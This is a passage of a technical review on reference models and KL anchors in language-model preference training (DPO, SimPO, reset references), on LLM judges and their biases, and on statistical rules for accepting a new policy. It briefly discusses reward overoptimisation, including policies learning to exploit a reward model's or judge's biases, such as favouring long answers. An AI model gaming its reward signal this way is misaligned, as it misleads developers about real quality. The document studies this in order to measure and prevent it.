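Changing $\beta$ also changed the second stage's penalty for moving away from the DPO model, because the weight of that penalty was proportional to the same $\beta$. The weight was almost eight times as large in the high-$\beta$ run as in the low-$\beta$ run, before an adjustment for how far the policy had moved. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the offline anchor from that of the later penalty.

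The measurements do not support the proposed mechanism either. Entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability more evenly, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three DPO models. During the second stage, the high-$\beta$ policy gained a little entropy instead of losing it. The paper's theory is also inconsistent. The main text states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the appendix derives the reverse. A simple case agrees with the appendix. If the reference gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 96% of the time at $\beta=0.31$ but only 60% of the time at $\beta=2.38$.

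The damage measure itself may have distorted the result. The difference inside the brackets was negative for most of training and reached about −3 million in the low-$\beta$ run, probably because that run's first measured accuracy was zero. With $\varepsilon$ at about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, a later accuracy of 36% would then produce a difference of about that size. Every step with any correct answers would also add nothing to the damage, so the low-$\beta$ run would look safe however its reward changed.

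Sahoo and colleagues recommend keeping $\beta$ below about 1.08. They got this limit by fitting a curve with three adjustable parameters to the three results, and they acknowledge that such a fit is exact by construction. They also acknowledge that the study needs more settings, models and tasks. For now, the study gives developers no good reason to weaken an offline anchor. Testing the idea properly would require holding the second-stage penalty fixed and repeating each setting several times.

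### Whether a reference model prevents overoptimisation

A different challenge to the anchor comes from SimPO, which performs well offline without a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that it follows from an objective that rewards entropy where DPO's penalises KL divergence:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,\hat r(x,y)-\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)\,]$$

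The best policy is proportional to $e^{\hat r/\alpha}$, so the reward equals $\alpha\log\pi$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. As in DPO, this constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. SimPO then adds an adjustment for length and a fixed margin by which the preferred answer should win.

Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a reference model is not necessary to prevent overoptimisation offline, as SimPO's success suggests, and not sufficient, as DPO's failures show. They also measured how much more probable the reference made the preferred answer than the rejected one during DPO training of a 1-billion-parameter model. The batch averages stayed within a narrow range, so the reference may have acted much like SimPO's fixed margin. On this view, stability depends on the learning rate, the margin and the size of the model together.

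The argument is suggestive, but the paper includes no offline experiment that removes only the reference. It also reports a failed attempt to reproduce the published results for χPO, whose heavier penalty is the main theoretical alternative to DPO's.

The reference mattered a great deal in their own online experiments, where policies kept sampling new summaries of TL;DR posts. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

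- At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where the KL penalty works well, every model with an entropy bonus overoptimised.
- At $10^{-7}$, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero.
- The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised with all six bonus weights, even at $5\times10^{-8}$, and never beat its starting model.

A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from its reference, which pulls the policy back, whereas an entropy bonus grows when the policy generates text to which it assigns low probability. If the average probability per token falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the length-adjusted bonus rises by 2.3 times its weight. Reversing the sign of the bonus stopped the collapse in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each configuration ran only once, on a single task, so the middle-sized model's unexpected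 position as the least stable may be chance.

These results suggest that the reference model is optional when the policy learns only from a fixed dataset, but much harder to do without once the policy trains on its own new answers.

### Reweighting the pairs as the policy moves

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) keep the reference model and examine why DPO's built-in penalty fades. Near the start of training, the DPO loss contains a term that grows with the square of the gap between the two log-ratios. When computed on answers sampled from the current policy, this term pushes in the same direction as a KL penalty. But DPO computes it on the dataset's answers, and the push can weaken or reverse as the policy moves away from them.

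Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight, capped at $c$:

$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},\;c\right)$$

The paper prints a maximum here but describes a cap. If the preferred answer has become ten times more probable and the rejected one ten times less, the weight is still 1. If both have become ten times less probable, the weight falls to 0.01 and the pair has almost no influence on training. Training therefore slows as the policy moves away from the data, which works like early stopping without a validation set.

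Nguyen and colleagues tested the weighted version on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a separate reward model in place of human preferences. On TL;DR summaries with a light anchor ($\beta=0.01$), DPO and most of its variants reached their best quality after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version kept improving or held steady, and its KL divergence levelled off at about 30. The next table covers dialogue. Its first column gives wins against the dataset's preferred answers, averaged over three runs, and the other two columns show results for models trained on UltraFeedback.

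| Method | Anthropic dialogue, wins | AlpacaEval 2.0, wins | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance weights | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The gains over DPO on the last two benchmarks are small. One reason may be that the theory requires the dataset's answers to come from the reference model, but UltraFeedback's come from other models, so the ratio corrects for the wrong distribution. The method is a better choice for a developer who collected comparisons on the starting model's own answers.

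### References that move during training

A fixed reference becomes more restrictive as the policy improves, so some methods let it follow the policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, divide the KL penalty between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\beta\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big]$$

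This equals, up to a constant, a penalty on distance from a single blended reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. If there are only two possible answers, and the starting model gives one of them 1% of the time while the current policy gives it 50% of the time, the blend at $\alpha=0.1$ gives it about 39% of the time.

Each round's best policy is proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$. If the rounds continue until the policy stops changing, we can set $\pi=\pi_t$ and solve:

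$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)}$$

With exact optimisation and a fixed reward scale, the policy ends where an ordinary KL penalty of weight $\alpha\beta$ would have put it. For $\beta=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.1$, that weight is 0.005. Each step is conservative, but the penalty on total drift can be a tenth of what $\beta$ alone suggests. At $\alpha=0$, nothing limits the total drift.

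The DAR algorithm samples answers from the current policy and trains the policy to imitate them. An answer gets more weight the higher its reward, and less weight the more its probability has risen relative to the starting model. With Qwen2-7B, DAR's answers beat the starting model's 92.42% of the time on average over three tasks, compared with 85.15% for GRPO. Most of that lead came from summaries, where DAR scored 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. The two methods were nearly level on harmlessness.

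Comparing ordinary PPO with a version that has both KL terms tests the idea better than comparing DAR with GRPO, which differ in more than their reference. The PPO version with both terms won 58.5% of direct comparisons on helpfulness. Lowering $\alpha$ kept improving the judged results but also lengthened the answers. At $\alpha=0$, answers became needlessly long and 8% of them never reached an end marker, so even a small KL penalty for departing from the starting model was worth keeping.

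Ackermann and colleagues studied a simpler scheme that replaces the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals during training. The table shows how often the generated summaries scored higher than the dataset's reference summaries under a large reward model, which also supplied the preference labels.

| Model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
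| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped GRPO substantially in three of the four models. In theory, $i$ rounds at weight $\beta$ lead to the same best policy as one round at $\beta/i$, so five rounds at 0.1 should match one at 0.02. But no fixed weight tried on the smaller Pythia model did as well as resetting. The proposed explanation is the path that training takes. Within each round, the gradient first jumped, then shrank after the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. Resetting as soon as the reward stalls would lose this gain in accuracy.

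On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed KL penalty for one of three model sizes and worse for the other two, so the gains on summaries may not generalise.

Moving references help less when the dataset is fixed. DAR needs fresh samples from the current policy at every step, and resetting the reference changed DPO's results by less than two points in either direction. A developer who trains only on recorded comparisons can keep the starting model as a fixed reference and focus on choosing $\beta$ and the number of passes through the data.

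## Judging the trained policy against its reference

A policy trained with an anchor may beat its starting model even if the anchor contributed nothing, because preference training alone usually improves a model somewhat. To measure the anchor's contribution, the developer has to train more policies that each differ from the first in one respect.

### Comparisons that isolate the anchor

| Compare the anchored policy with | What a difference shows |
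|---|---|
| The same method without the anchor | The effect of the anchor |
| A policy trained by imitation alone | What the preference data added to copying |
| The starting model | Whether training helped at all |
| The same method anchored to worse references | Whether the quality of the references matters |

The worse references can come from a weaker model that answers the same prompts at about the same length. If training with them works just as well, the anchor only restrains training in general, and a KL penalty towards the starting model might do the same with fewer resources. Every version needs the same amount of tuning, or the comparison may only show which one the developer tuned best.

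An experiment with simulated robots shows why the unanchored version matters. In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) trained policies on nine preference datasets and scored each policy on the usual scale, where an expert gets 100.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.8 |
| Learned reward, no anchor | 57.9 |
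| Learned reward, KL penalty | 58.9 |
| Learned reward, actions confined to a small range around the imitation policy's | 74.4 |
| Standard offline algorithm with the true reward | 81.2 |

The policy trained with the KL penalty scores ten points higher than the imitation policy but only one point higher than the policy trained without the penalty, and the penalty helped on just five of the nine datasets. The design also favoured the unanchored policy, because starting from the imitation policy already gave it a kind of anchor. The scores are for the best policy found at any point in training, which hides any later decline. A fairer test would choose the checkpoint by a rule that doesn't use the true reward.

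Shi and colleagues also varied reference quality by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct once with references from DeepSeek-V3 and once with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

| Training | AlpacaEval, strong references | AlpacaEval, weaker references | Arena-Hard, strong references | Arena-Hard, weaker references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| Imitation alone | 53.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
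| Imitation, then DPO with a judge that sees no reference | 67.5 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| Imitation, then DPO with a judge that sees the reference | 73.1 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

With the weaker references, the final model scored 29 points lower on AlpacaEval, and most of that drop had already occurred in the imitation stage. On Arena-Hard, it scored less than half a point lower, so the result on one benchmark would not have predicted the result on the other.

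### Choosing the judge

The reward model used in training can't judge the trained policy, because training selected the policy for scoring well on that model. Fresh prompts don't solve this. If the reward model overrates long answers and the policy has learned to write them, the reward model will overrate them on new prompts too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy trained on a language model's verdicts can learn to exploit that model's biases. The final judge should therefore also differ from any model that labelled the training data.

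Human raters give the most direct evidence of what people prefer, but they are slow and expensive, and an authoritative tone or neat formatting can bias their judgments. Checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests, don't depend on taste and can reveal that the policy has lost skills the reward model never measured. But a checker that looks only at the final answer scores a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same as a sound solution.

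Separate judge models can compare thousands of answers, enough to detect small differences and to break results down by type of prompt, but they have known biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that judges are sensitive to the order of the answers and favour their own text. It also cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ones, and another in which a panel of small judges from different model families followed human raters better than one large judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds that judges may favour answers with citations even if the citations are fabricated.

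Comparing each pair in both orders deals with the first bias. For the other biases, the developer needs human verdicts on a sample of the same comparisons, and should check that those verdicts came from people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a benchmark in which people had labelled only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated to human scores had labelled the others.

The human sample makes it possible to correct the judge's figures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate instead of treating its verdicts as the truth. In a simple version without ties, let $p$ be the share of prompts on which people prefer the new policy's answer. Let $t$ be the share of these wins that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of the policy's losses that the judge mistakes for wins. The judge then reports a win rate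 of

$$w=p\,t+(1-p)\,f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{w-f}{t-f}$$

Suppose a judge prefers the new policy's output to the reference's in 56% of comparisons. Let $t$ be the probability that the judge picks the new policy's output when it is better, and $f$ the probability that the judge picks it when it is worse. If $t=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, the true win rate is 60%. If $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, it is 43%, so the new policy is worse than the reference. Both judges would be right 80% of the time on a balanced set of comparisons, so a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to work out the true win rate.

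### When the judge sees a reference answer

Showing a judge a good answer helps weak judges most. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it raised Mistral-7B's agreement with human choices from 47.0% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

Whether it helps also depends on how many different answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge to find errors in news summaries and in answers to factual questions, and varied what else the judge saw. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flagged and the share of correct items it did not flag. Guessing would score 50%.

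| The judge also sees | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| The source material | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| A correct reference answer | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Both | 61.8% | 90.3% |

When judging summaries, giving the judge a reference as well as the source article removed most of the benefit of having the article. The share of correct sentences that the judge wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%, probably because it treated facts missing from the reference as unsupported. This result comes from one judge and one dataset, but it held in two repeat runs. Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for missing source material. On a separate set of factual claims, the best of three judges scored 58.7% without the source document, below the 77.5% that the worst scored with it.

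Judges may also ignore a reference that contradicts the answer they would otherwise give. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade strictly by the answer supplied. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen-3-30B scored 49.3% after the swap, and its reasoning version scored 85.2%. The problem is much smaller with recent reasoning models, but it still matters for developers who use older or cheaper judges with references that reflect recently changed facts.

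A judge used to measure an anchor's effect should never see the references used in training. An anchored policy has learned to give answers that resemble them, so it would have an advantage over the unanchored one even if its answers were no better. For open-ended prompts, the judge should see any source documents instead. For questions with one right answer, it can see a separately checked answer.

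### How many prompts a comparison needs

For a win rate $\hat p$ on $n$ independent prompts, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

A reported win rate of 56% on 150 prompts, as RPO achieved against DPO, gives $0.56\pm0.079$, or about 48% to 64%, which includes a tie. To exclude a tie at the same win rate, the margin has to shrink to six points:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.56\times0.44}{0.06^2}\approx263$$

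Even with 263 prompts, if the true win rate is 56%, about half of all tests will give a lower win rate and fail to exclude a tie. Raising the chance of excluding a tie to 80% takes about 540 prompts. If the observed win rate is only 52%, excluding a tie takes about 2,400.

Missing verdicts add uncertainty that the interval does not include. Liu and colleagues started with 200 prompts and kept the 150 for which GPT-4 gave a usable verdict. If the other 50 had all been ties, each counted as half a win, the win rate would have been 54.5%.

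Using the test prompts to choose among several policies brings back the optimiser's curse. If ten policies are all exactly as good as the reference and the developer tests each on its own 150 prompts, the highest of the ten win rates will average about 56%. A developer who has used one set of prompts to choose $\beta$ or a checkpoint therefore needs a fresh set for the final comparison.

### Estimating a policy's value from logs

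A hospital can't try out a dosing rule on patients merely to learn its win rate. High-confidence off-policy evaluation instead uses records of past decisions to calculate a value that the new policy very probably exceeds. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this into a procedure for accepting or refusing a policy. Each recorded trajectory $\tau$ has a total reward $R(\tau)$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an importance weight

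$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_t\mid x_t)}$$

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce a trajectory $\tau$, its return $R(\tau)$ gets a weight $w(\tau)$ of 2. The average of $w(\tau)R(\tau)$ over the old policy's trajectories is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

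A few huge weights can dominate this average, so the method caps each product at a limit $c$. Capping can only lower the estimate, which is safe for a lower bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar X_c-s_c\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\log(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\bar X_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the capped products. Thomas and colleagues also give two tighter bounds, which rest on assumptions that hold only approximately.

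Their procedure uses a fifth of the records to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it once. It returns the candidate if the lower bound on the candidate's value is at least as high as the old policy's estimated value, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. On a simulated task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the procedure could approve an improvement after 900 trajectories using the strict bound. Restricting the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, itself a kind of anchor, reduced this to 400.

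The weights become unreliable for long text because they multiply at every word. Suppose that at each word the old model chooses equally between two options, while the new model chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The average squared weight is then $0.6^2/0.5+0.4^2/0.5=1.04$ for one word and $1.04^T$ for $T$ words. Dividing the number of records by this figure gives roughly the equivalent number of direct samples from the new model.

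| Words | Average squared weight | Value of 10,000 logged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 6,800 samples |
| 200 | 2,550 | 4 samples |
| 500 | 330 million | Less than one sample |

A typical 200-word logged answer has a weight of about 0.02, so the estimate depends on a few answers with very large weights. Capping the weights doesn't solve this. With a cap of $c=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term of the bound alone subtracts 0.86 from a value that can't exceed 1, and a much lower cap discards most of the estimate. The weights also require the old policy's probabilities, which don't exist when people wrote the logged answers.

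Other methods need less data but make more assumptions. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) learns a model of the environment and evaluates the policy in it. For chatbot answers, the corresponding model would be a reward model, but a separate test is needed precisely because reward models make errors.

A chatbot developer can sample new answers without showing them to users, and have raters judge them directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) applies the accept-or-refuse rule this way. The trained model answers held-out prompts, and a cost model scores how harmful each answer is. The procedure returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average harm is low enough. If not, the developer may go back to the base model.

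In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the procedure never returned an unsafe model, which is consistent with its permitted failure rate of 10%. But the statistical test measured safety with the same cost model that guided training, so the guarantee covers only that model's scores. Applying the same test to human ratings would give a guarantee about human judgement.

### A rule for accepting, retuning or keeping the reference

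Before the first test, the developer should fix the number of attempts, the number of prompts and the largest acceptable drop on each checkable task. Each attempt uses fresh prompts. Raters compare the new policy's answers with those of the policy that would otherwise stay in use, seeing them in random order and without knowing which policy wrote which. The existing policy is the reference policy if it can answer new prompts, or the starting model if people wrote the references.

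| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the win rate is above 50%, and no checkable task has dropped too far | Accept the new policy |
| The interval includes 50%, or a checkable task has dropped too far, and attempts remain | Retune and test again |
| The whole interval is below 50%, or no attempts remain | Keep the reference policy |

Each attempt is another chance to accept a worse policy by luck. In an erratum to the 2015 paper, Thomas (2017) corrected the limit on this risk over $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$. Ten rounds at 5% each could therefore carry a risk of up to 50%. To keep the total risk at 5% over four attempts, each attempt's risk can be at most 1.25%, so 2.24 replaces 1.96 in the interval. A win rate of 56% then needs about 344 prompts to pass. Adding prompts to an undecided test and checking again counts as another attempt.

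The earlier comparisons show what to retune. If the unanchored version did better than the trained policy, the anchor is too strong or its references are poor. If imitation alone did as well as the trained policy, changing the anchor's weight is unlikely to help until the developer has preference data that include behaviour better than the references.

Sometimes a developer only needs the new policy to be about as good as the reference, for instance when it is cheaper to run. The rule can then require the interval to stay above 47% instead of 50%. If the two policies win equally often, a single test at the 95% level needs about 1,070 prompts to meet this requirement.
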